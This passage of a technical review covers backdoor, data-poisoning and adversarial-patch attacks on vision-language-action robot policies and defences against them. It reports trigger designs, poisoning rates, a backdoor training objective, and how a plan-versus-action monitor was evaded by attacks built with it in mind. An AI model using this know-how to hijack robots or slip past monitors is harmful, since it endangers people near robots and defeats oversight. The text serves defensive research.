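The figures for π0-FAST are uncertain because its average at the same poisoning rate is 43.20% elsewhere in the paper, with 3.3% on Goal instead of 10.0%.

The paper also leaves some doubt about what the policies learned. It describes adding the object to the original images and replacing the original actions. If nothing else in the images changed, they would show the hand following the old path while the actions followed the new one, and the policy could not learn to correct its course. The high success rates suggest that the images did match the actions, since OpenVLA sees only the current image and could hardly complete a sequence if it had trained on mismatched pairs.

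Li and colleagues trained two backdoored π0-FAST policies on a real Franka arm, one to throw a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and one to put it on a plate. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials on average, nearly as often as the policies did their normal task (60%). Without results for an unpoisoned policy, we can't tell whether the poisoning made the normal behaviour worse.

BackdoorVLA did better on this arm than TabVLA, although forcing a whole sequence should be harder than forcing one gripper command. The trigger phrase may have helped, because it stays the same however the arm moves. The robot also had the whole rollout to reach the target and didn't have to react at a particular moment.

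### Why long tasks are harder

Success was lowest on the Long suite, at 28.07%. Li and colleagues explain that its tasks are diverse and have few demonstrations, so the poisoned examples can't cover all the variations. The other suites have just as many demonstrations per task, so the Long suite's demonstrations must be few only relative to how long and varied its tasks are.

The results for OpenVLA support this explanation. Its success on Long rose from 7.8% with 2% poisoning to 19.2% with 4% and 49.4% with 10%. But more poisoning made little difference to SpatialVLA (17.8%, 21.0% and 23.0%) or π0-FAST (44%, 44% and 40%).

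SpatialVLA and π0-FAST may instead be limited by how well they perform normal tasks. Without the triggers, SpatialVLA completed 19.0% of its normal tasks on Long, slightly less than the 21.0% it completed of the attacker's tasks. π0-FAST completed 55% of its normal tasks. OpenVLA completed 76.6% of its normal tasks but 19.2% of the attacker's, so it had the most room to improve with extra poisoned examples.

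The length of the target sequence also matters by itself, because every stage has to work. An earlier backdoor, GoBA, helps to separate this effect from the difficulty of the suite. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, a month before BackdoorVLA. Its target in every suite was the same short task of picking up a box with a toxic warning label, which was also the trigger, and putting it on the right side of the table. On OpenVLA, this succeeded in 59.6% of rollouts on Long and in 53.0% to 63.1% on the other suites. The scenes and instructions in Long are therefore not much of an obstacle when the attacker's task is short.

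GoBA also gave the policy many more examples of each target. At a 10% poisoning rate, it added about 55 poisoned demonstrations, all of the same task, to a suite of 500 normal ones. LIBERO provides slightly fewer than that for an ordinary task, and BackdoorVLA divided about 20 among as many as ten targets. We can't tell from this comparison how much of GoBA's advantage on Long came from the short target and how much from the extra examples.

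Zhou and colleagues also found that, on OpenVLA, the robot completed the attacker's task in 58.4% of rollouts on average. In another 37%, it touched the box but failed to pick it up or put it in the right place. The trigger nearly always redirected the robot to the attacker's task, and most failures occurred while the robot was carrying out that task. These incomplete attempts were more common with objects that were harder to grasp.

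### Why the phrase alone did better

Li and colleagues also trained policies with only one of the two triggers. The table gives the targeted success rate, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Object only | Phrase only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.35% | 86.35% | 75.35% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.78% | 58.68% | 51.63% |
| π0-FAST | 41.50% | 55.00% | 48.23% |
| Average | 46.21% | 66.68% | 58.40% |

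The phrase did better than the object in all 12 combinations of policy and suite. A plausible reason is that the words are identical at every step, while an object looks different from each angle and may be partly hidden. *BEAT*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in agents that plan with vision-language models, also identifies changes in viewpoint and lighting as a problem for object triggers.

The gap was largest on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA reached the target 100% of the time with the phrase and 5.3% of the time with the object. A policy needs the instruction to tell that suite's tasks apart, so a new object may have little effect on its actions.

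It is less clear why adding the object to the phrase lowers the success rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two triggers interacting during training, without saying how. The policy may come to rely on the object and so learn less from the phrase. Something similar happened in TabVLA, where a policy trained with both text and visual triggers opened the gripper 100% of the time when Xu and colleagues removed the text, but only 1% of the time when they removed the visual trigger. If the same happened in BackdoorVLA, success with both triggers would fall toward the rate for the object alone, as it did. Testing the BackdoorVLA policies with one trigger at a time would show whether this is the reason.

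Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vision is the main route for such attacks. Their text trigger also worked every time with 5% poisoning, but at 1.25% its average success was 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 57.3 points over three training runs. This spread implies that it worked almost perfectly in two runs and hardly at all in the third. At 0.31%, it seems to have worked in only one run. The two papers may therefore disagree mainly because a text trigger needs more poisoned examples to work reliably. Xu and colleagues' visual trigger was also a mark at a fixed place in the image, which is easier to learn than an object seen from changing angles.

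### Backdoors in flow-matching policies

Poisoned demonstrations can plant a backdoor in policies such as π0, which produce continuous movements by refining noise. If a demonstration contains the attacker's actions A*, ordinary flow-matching training teaches the policy to move from the noise ε toward them, in the direction A* − ε. GoBA changed only the data, and its success rate was higher on π0 (97.0%) than on OpenVLA (58.4%). *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that backdoors designed for action tokens can't be applied directly to policies like π0. This is true of methods that swap one token for another, but poisoned demonstrations don't depend on tokens.

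FlowHijack gives the attacker control over the training as well. Its objective has three parts:

L = (1 − α − β) × L(normal) + α × L(backdoor) + β × L(speed)

Here α and β are weights that the attacker chooses. The backdoor term trains the policy to predict the direction A* − ε when the trigger is present, but only during the early part of the refinement, which sets the overall course of the movement. The speed term keeps the size of the predicted direction close to normal so that the robot doesn't move suspiciously fast.

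An and colleagues tried two kinds of target. One sends the robot to a fixed pose, and the other adds a constant offset to its normal actions so that it narrowly misses. With everyday triggers, such as an upside-down cup, between 58% and 100% of rollouts failed, depending on the suite and trigger. With an upright cup, only about 10% failed.

An and colleagues call the failure rate "attack success", so these figures don't show whether the robot reached the chosen pose or missed by the chosen amount. In another test, which gives some indirect evidence, they discarded every rollout that ended more than 10 cm from the normal goal. The remaining failures made up 82.2% of rollouts with the offset but only 17.8% with the fixed pose. The offset therefore mostly produced near misses, while the fixed-pose attack usually took the hand somewhere else.

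The early refinement steps are also vulnerable to run-time attacks, though in a different way. The *DRIFT* patch worked best when optimised against only the first step, making 99.8% of rollouts fail, compared with 77.5% when it targeted the first three. FlowHijack, by contrast, did poorly when its backdoor term covered too short a stretch of the refinement. *DRIFT* explains that different steps call for conflicting changes to the same few pixels. A backdoor doesn't face that conflict because training can adjust the policy's response at each step separately.

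Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of TRAP, report the strongest recent results for whole tasks in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. With 1% of demonstrations poisoned, or about five for a whole LIBERO suite, their backdoor completed the attacker's task in 78.3% of rollouts on π0, 80.3% on π0.5 and 75.3% on OpenVLA. When they ran GoBA and BackdoorVLA with the same 1%, both averaged under 18% on each of the four policies they tested.

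They attribute the low rates to a shortage of examples and to clean demonstrations undoing what the poisoned ones teach. Chen, Long and colleagues, in *ATAAT* (2026), describe the same conflict and report targeted success above 80% after separating the clean and poisoned updates. Huang, Chen and colleagues also separate them, by training one set of added weights on clean data and another on poisoned data, then merging both into the policy. They also optimise the trigger object's appearance. All this requires control of the training process, whereas GoBA and BackdoorVLA need only the data, so the comparison is between attackers with very different access. The Long suite was still the hardest for Huang, Chen and colleagues' method on every policy, by 6 to 11 points.

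### Are backdoors better suited to precise sequences?

Li and colleagues preferred backdoors to run-time attacks on the grounds that training can teach a policy new actions. Their experiments don't test that claim, since the targets in simulation came from tasks in the same benchmark. BackdoorVLA may mostly have taught the policies when to use a skill they were learning anyway.

For tasks a policy already knows, changing the instruction seems to work about as well as planting a backdoor. The altered instructions of Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected OpenVLA at most 64% of the time and π0-FAST at most 80%, counting the cases they excluded, compared with 75.35% and 48.23% for BackdoorVLA. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for a new wording for each scene and checked the final outcome, whereas BackdoorVLA's single pair of triggers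 worked across many scenes and Li and colleagues checked for a sequence. Neither result shows that a robot can reproduce exact commands within a stated tolerance.

The two attacks also need different access. A backdoor attacker has to get demonstrations into the training set, perhaps long before the robot is in use, but doesn't have to know the finished model or search for anything at run time. Redirection doesn't change the training, but the attacker has to try many wordings on the policy and then change the instruction. BackdoorVLA's most effective trigger is a phrase, which also has to get into the instruction, and someone able to put it there may not need a backdoor to redirect the robot. An object has the advantage of only needing to be within view of the camera, but it was the weaker trigger in Li and colleagues' tests.

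GoBA is better evidence that a backdoor can teach something new. The warning-label box was not part of the normal tasks, and people recorded new demonstrations of the robot moving it. π0 learned this almost perfectly. But picking up a box and putting it down is much like the other tasks in LIBERO. Planting a movement unlike anything in the clean demonstrations would test the claim more directly.

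## Defences and where in the control loop they act

A defence can act anywhere between the policy's inputs and the arm's movements. A defence near the inputs has to detect tampering with an image, an instruction or the training data, while one near the movements can limit the damage whatever the cause. But a robot moves in much the same way whether it puts a bowl on the right plate or the wrong one, so its movements alone reveal little about whether it is doing the user's task or the attacker's.

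### Filtering the camera image

The easiest defence is to process each image before the policy receives it. Wang and colleagues tried four filters against their own patches. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction leaves fewer shades of each colour, median blur replaces each pixel with the median of those around it, and Gaussian noise adds random speckle. They tested each filter at several strengths, but most of them did not stop the patches.

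Wang and colleagues, a separate group that made patches from the opening part of a rollout, also found that filtering made little difference. OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of rollouts on average without a filter, 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with Gaussian blur.

These filters mostly remove fine detail, so they may work better against attacks that change every pixel slightly, as FreezeVLA does, than against patches. A patch is a solid block of the image, and one shaped like a robot joint keeps that shape when slightly blurred. A filter strong enough to erase it would probably obscure the bowl too.

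Some recent defences are designed specifically against patch attacks on robots. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses feedback from the policy's attention, which reflects how much weight the policy gives to each part of the image. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence, meaning one that aims to prove that no attack within stated limits can succeed. A guarantee about each separate action would not be enough for a robot, because small permitted errors could still add up over a rollout.

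### Comparing the image with the joint sensors

A patch can change how the arm appears to the policy, but not the readings from the arm's joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* relies on this difference to detect attacks. The defence uses the joint angles, a 3D model of the arm and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then checks where the policy's image encoder finds robot-like features, using clean recordings to learn what robot and background features normally look like.

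The mismatch score is

D = √(Σ πₖ dₖ²)

πₖ is the share of the robot-like evidence in image region k, and dₖ is the distance from that region to the nearest one where the arm should be. If all the evidence lies on the arm, D is zero. If a patch shifts 20% of the evidence to a spot ten regions away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5 regions. When D passes a threshold, the defence hides the regions outside the arm that contribute most to it, a few at a time, until D falls or the defence reaches its limit on how much it can hide.

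The researchers tested this defence on OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO, against several kinds of patch including those from TMA, and on a real WidowX arm. They report accurate detection and higher task success under attack. They also tried two attacks designed to evade the check, one that preserved the robot's features and one that kept the mismatch score low. Both did less damage than the original attacks, so an attacker seems to face a trade-off between staying hidden and disrupting the robot. But they tested only these two evasion strategies, and a more inventive attacker might find a better compromise.

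The defence needs no retraining, but it needs a calibrated camera. If the camera were knocked out of place, the score would presumably rise without any attack. The defence also can't detect attacks that leave the policy's view of the arm intact, such as an altered instruction or possibly a patch that makes the policy pick up a knife instead of a carrot.

### Cleaning up the instruction

Text is easier to repair than an image because a robot usually has a limited number of sensible commands. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning the instruction before it reached π0.5 on the Goal suite. The table gives the share of normal success that remained, the success rate of their redirection attack and the share of instructions each method changed.

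| Cleaning step | Normal success kept | Attack success | Instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Standardising Unicode characters | 99.7% | 92.4% | 18.9% |
| Standardising spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% | 41.8% |
| Removing punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% | 73.6% |
| Correcting spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% | 82.7% |
| Replacing with the nearest known command | 94.2% | 7.4% | 100% |

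Spelling correction removed about two-thirds of the attack's success. It left 17.3% of the instructions unchanged, which can't account for all of the remaining 31.8%. Some attacks must therefore have worked even after the corrector changed the text, perhaps because it chose the wrong word.

Replacing the whole instruction with the closest entry on a list of approved commands worked best. It also reduced normal success by 5.8%, presumably because some ordinary instructions matched the wrong entry or a wording that the policy handled less well. A larger drawback, which the table doesn't show, is that the robot can then do only the tasks on the list, whereas one of the main attractions of a VLA is that people can give it instructions in their own words.

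### Looking for a planted trigger

A backdoor is harder to filter out, because its trigger can be an ordinary object or phrase. The BackdoorVLA paper tested several defences on OpenVLA with both triggers present. The table gives the average rate at which the robot still carried out the attacker's sequence.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 75.35% |
| Random smoothing (noise added to the image) | 75.63% |
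| SmoothLLM (random changes to the instruction) | 75.63% |
| A language model that looks for suspicious instructions | 54.67% |
| Protective text placed before the instruction | 0% |

Random smoothing had no useful effect, which is unsurprising when the trigger is an object as large as a cup. The protective text stopped every attack, but only by disabling the robot. Success on normal tasks also fell to 0%, probably because the policy had never seen such text in training.

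The language model reduced the attack's success from 90% to 50% on the Spatial suite but made no difference on the Long suite. Combining it with random smoothing gave an average of 55.95%, no better than the language model alone.

*TMT* proposes a detector that checks for backdoors while the robot runs, including on tasks new to the detector. Checking the demonstrations before training might be simpler. BackdoorVLA's poisoned demonstrations pair an instruction with the wrong task, so a person who compared the two would have a fair chance of noticing. But few developers could check hundreds of thousands of recordings from many sources by hand.

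### Training the encoder to ignore patches

A developer can also change the policy itself. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* presents a patch attack and a training method to resist it. The attack targets the image encoder rather than the robot's actions. The attacker optimises a patch to move the encoder's features as far as possible from their normal values and to change how closely they match the words of the instruction. This requires the encoder's weights, but not the rest of the policy or knowledge of how the robot moves. Such an attack can be used on policies of different designs, but the attacker can't use it to choose what the robot does.

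The defence trains the encoder to produce nearly the same features with and without a patch:

L = ½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v + δ) − E₀(v)‖²

Here E₀ is the original encoder, E is the new one, v is an image and v + δ is that image with a patch. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the encoder to ignore the patch. The method makes new patches throughout training so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one. Because the features stay close to their original values, developers can put the new encoder into the existing policy without retraining the rest.

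The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates before and after this training. The last two columns are for the older distance-based and position-based patches.

| Suite | No patch | Random noise | Model-agnostic patch | Distance-based patch | Position-based patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 100 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 100 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 92.1 → 43.9 |
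| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 98.9 → 68.3 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 100 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 | 99.6 → 86.7 |

The training lowered the success rate on clean tasks by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, though Spatial and Object lost four to five. Afterwards, a patch of random noise did almost no harm, but optimised patches still did a good deal. The model-agnostic patch caused failure in about 83% of the Long rollouts that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 26% on Spatial. A longer task gives even a weakened patch more steps in which to push the arm off course, so a defence that only reduces the error at each step may do little for long tasks.

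All these tests were in simulation, and none involved an attacker who made new patches to defeat the retrained encoder.

A second camera may also help. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both also use a wrist camera. With a separate patch in each camera's view, the average failure rate rose from 2.8% to 64.8% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.7% to 46.1% on π0. The paper suggests that OpenVLA is more vulnerable because nearly all its training images show the arm from a similar angle, so its encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance. This explanation would fit the arm-like patterns in the patches, but the three policies differ in many other ways.

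RobustVLA, a method published in 2026, trains a policy against worst-case disturbances within a small limit. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* tested it on simulated arms with worn joints and similar faults. RobustVLA changed the success rate without faults by less than one point. With the faults, average success rose from 49.1% to 49.8% on π0.5 but fell from 41.7% to 38.8% on π0. On two real arms, it raised success by 7 to 11 points. None of these tests involved a patch.

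### Comparing the plan with the action

If a policy writes a plan before it acts, a monitor can check whether its actions match the plan. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* measured how well such a monitor separates attacked cases from normal ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the monitor rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

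When the attack swapped one object for another in the plan, the monitor's AUC was 0.996. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of normal cases, it caught every swap. The researchers then tried two attacks designed with the monitor in mind, and the AUC fell to 0.493 for one and 0.259 for the other. At the same threshold, the monitor caught less than 2% of each attack. An AUC of 0.259 means the attacked cases usually looked less suspicious than the normal ones.

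The monitor was also poor at detecting a standard attack on the camera image, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.69. It looks for a mismatch between the plan and the action, so it cannot find an attack that changes both together. TRAP optimises its patches to do this.

### Limits on speed, force and workspace

After the policy has chosen a command, a separate controller can refuse to carry it out. Wang and colleagues list the usual protections for people who work near robots: limits on speed and force, zones the arm can't enter, prediction of where a person will move, and systems that respond after a collision. Although engineers designed them mainly for natural hazards, not attackers, these protections have the advantage of not needing to recognise an attack. A force limit reduces the harm from a blow whether a patch, a backdoor or a software error caused it.

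Speed and workspace limits do little against an attack that stays within normal movement. In the 40-step reach example, a sideways bias of 1 mm per step was enough to miss the bowl, yet it makes each 5 mm movement only 2% longer. No speed limit that still lets the robot work would prevent this. If the robot needs to reach both the stove and the plate, a workspace limit can't stop an attack from sending it to the wrong one. Limits also don't stop an attack that freezes the arm, because a stationary arm doesn't exceed any of them.

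A controller can also check the predicted path of a whole action chunk before executing any of it. For relative commands, it adds up the movements to find where the hand would go, then rejects the chunk if the path would hit something or leave the permitted area. Detecting a subtler error requires an independent reference for where the hand should go. If the same policy produces that reference from the same patched image, the reference and the chunk may be wrong in the same way.

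*ActFovea* (2026) argues that checking single images or single actions is not enough, because smooth deviations can build up within a chunk. It proposes checking whether the actions and the camera images stay consistent over time.

### When the arm does exactly what the policy commands

Robots can also compare each command with the movement that follows. This finds mechanical faults well but says almost nothing about attacks, because the total error has two parts:

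executed − intended = (commanded − intended) + (executed − commanded)

The intended movement is the one the user's task requires. An attack on the policy causes the error in the first bracket, while worn gears or a heavy load cause the error in the second. The robot can measure only the second error, because it has access to the policy's commands but not to the intended movement.

Self-compensating VLA, which *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* introduced in September 2026, is built on this measurement. After each step, it calculates the residual

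η = executed movement − commanded movement

and sets a corrected target for training, equal to the command minus η. If the policy commands 5 mm and a worn arm moves 4 mm, η is −1 mm and the target is 6 mm. The method then adjusts a small set of added weights so that the policy learns to ask for 6 mm in similar situations. It does this while the robot works, without anyone labelling successes or failures.

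If a patch makes the policy command a 5 mm move to the left when it should go forward, and the arm moves exactly 5 mm to the left, the residual is zero and the comparison detects no error. If the worn arm moved only 4 mm, the method would learn to correct the missing millimetre and so carry out the malicious command more accurately. Reducing execution error could therefore help an attacker who wants a precise result.

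ExecGap is a partial exception, because it steers the policy toward commands the arm can't carry out well, which should increase the residual. But an alarm would have to distinguish the attack from the normal residual, which is already large, averaging 32.9% of the normalised command on a new Piper arm and 35.0% on one used for a year.

The researchers built self-compensating VLA to handle execution errors and did not test it against attacks. In seven simulated scenarios of wear, load and temperature change, it raised the average success rate from 49.1% to 56.6% on π0.5 and from 41.7% to 44.2% on π0. Without any fault, the success rate fell by 1.2 points on π0.5 and rose by 1.5 points on π0. On the two real arms, the average success rate rose from 38–43% to 71–76%, with 25 attempts at each of four tasks.

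A simpler correction, which subtracted the average residual of one chunk from the commands in the next, did much worse, reducing π0's simulated success from 41.7% to 23.6%. The error probably changes too much with the arm's position and recent movements for a fixed correction to work.

### How quickly a defence has to act

Even a perfect detector does not undo the movements a robot has already made under attack. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu and colleagues measured how soon a defence must remove a patch for OpenVLA-OFT to finish its task on the Long suite. They saved the simulator's state at several times after the patch began to affect the policy's actions, removed the patch and let the policy continue. The table gives the share of rollouts that then succeeded, along with results for two comparisons: errors of the same size in a constant direction, and a patch of random content.

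| Time since the patch took effect | After the attack | After errors in a constant direction | After a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 1 chunk (0.4 seconds) | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 2 chunks (0.8 seconds) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 5 chunks (2 seconds) | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

A detector that needs two seconds to reach a decision would be too late for almost two-thirds of these rollouts. The standard LIBERO snapshot omits some state, including the gripper's internal command, so the researchers had to save that state separately to make a resumed rollout match the original.

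Replanning more often would help once the patch is out of view, because the robot would receive its first clean image sooner. While the patch is in view, each new image may only produce another wrong command.

Wu and colleagues also trained the policy to recover with the patch still visible. They collected states reached under attack, kept those from which the robot could finish the task only if the patch was removed, and trained a small set of added weights to choose the action the policy would have chosen without the patch. Switching to these weights after one chunk raised success on Long from 7.7% to 47.4%, and later switches helped much less. The test patches were new but came from the same model-agnostic attack method as the training patches. The experiment was in simulation with digitally added patches, and the researchers chose when to switch instead of using a detector.

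### Returning to familiar positions

Another way to limit errors is to give the policy less of the task. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional motion planner for movement through empty space and the VLA only for grasping and placing. The system finds the objects with a depth camera, picks the one relevant to the next step and plans a collision-free path to a point above it. The VLA takes over until the gripper opens or closes, and then control returns to the planner.

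The method was designed for speed, and it completed tasks on a real arm up to 2.5 times faster. It also raised the success rate of a weak policy, SmolVLA, on ten tasks from the Object suite from 39.0% to 77.0% with one planner and 82.0% with another. On three longer tasks, SmolVLA's success rate rose from 5.3% to 24.7% and 29.3%, respectively. π0.5's success rate on the Object tasks stayed at 99%. In the hardest real task, stacking three blocks, π0.5 succeeded 17 times out of 20 instead of 14, but this difference could easily be chance.

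Agrawal and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller compounding errors. The policy has fewer steps in which to go wrong, and the planner brings the arm back to a familiar position before each grasp or placement. Under the quadratic bound, a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step allowed about 5 spoiled steps in a task of 100. If the policy controls only two stretches of 23 steps, and the planner undoes any error between them, the bound falls to about 0.55.

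This study did not test any attacks. The planner should remove much of the drift that a patch causes while the hand is travelling, but the policy still controls the grasp, which a patch can spoil. The system also chooses its target object using the VLA's features for the image and instruction. If an attack changes that choice, the planner will take the hand to the wrong object by a reliable, collision-free path, without the drift that would otherwise have hindered the attacker. The method currently covers only pick-and-place tasks.

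### Stopping a stalled robot

A frozen policy never opens or closes its gripper, so SkipVLA would keep waiting for that until time ran out. A simple timer could detect the freeze by raising an alarm when the hand has hardly moved for several seconds. The delay before the alarm can't be too short, because robots also pause in normal work.

The robot's response to the alarm also matters. If the robot stops and waits, an attacker who wanted to halt it has still succeeded, although someone now knows about the attack. Calling a person or handing control to a separate policy would be more useful.

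A timer does not detect a redirected robot, because the robot is making steady progress on the wrong task. A monitor must measure progress toward the user's goal to detect this, preferably with a camera and a model that the attack does not affect. Wu and colleagues mention existing monitors that estimate progress or uncertainty and call a recovery policy, but these are designed mainly for ordinary failures.

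### Attackers who know the defence

The plan-and-action monitor went from nearly perfect to useless once the attacker took it into account. Results against an attacker who is unaware of a defence are therefore best treated as an upper limit on its protection.

| Defence | Tested against attacks | Attacker knew the defence | Simulation or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | Yes | No | Simulation |
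| Comparison with joint sensors | Yes | Yes, less damage | Both (evasion tests apparently in simulation) |
| Cleaning the instruction | Yes | No | Simulation |
| Defences tried on BackdoorVLA | Yes | No | Simulation |
| Retraining the image encoder | Yes | No | Simulation |
| Comparing plan and action | Yes | Yes, detection failed | Simulation |
| Training to recover under attack | Yes | No | Simulation |
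| Self-compensating VLA | No | – | Both |
| SkipVLA | No | – | Both |

Filtering images and retraining the encoder are probably easier to evade than replacing the instruction with an approved command. An attacker who knows that a filter blurs each image can blur the images while optimising the patch, and one who has the retrained encoder can optimise against it. To evade the replacement step, the altered text would have to be closer to the attacker's command than to the user's, but the redirection attack depends on text that still looks like the user's command. An attacker could exploit two approved commands that differ by only a few letters, so wording the commands as differently as possible would help.
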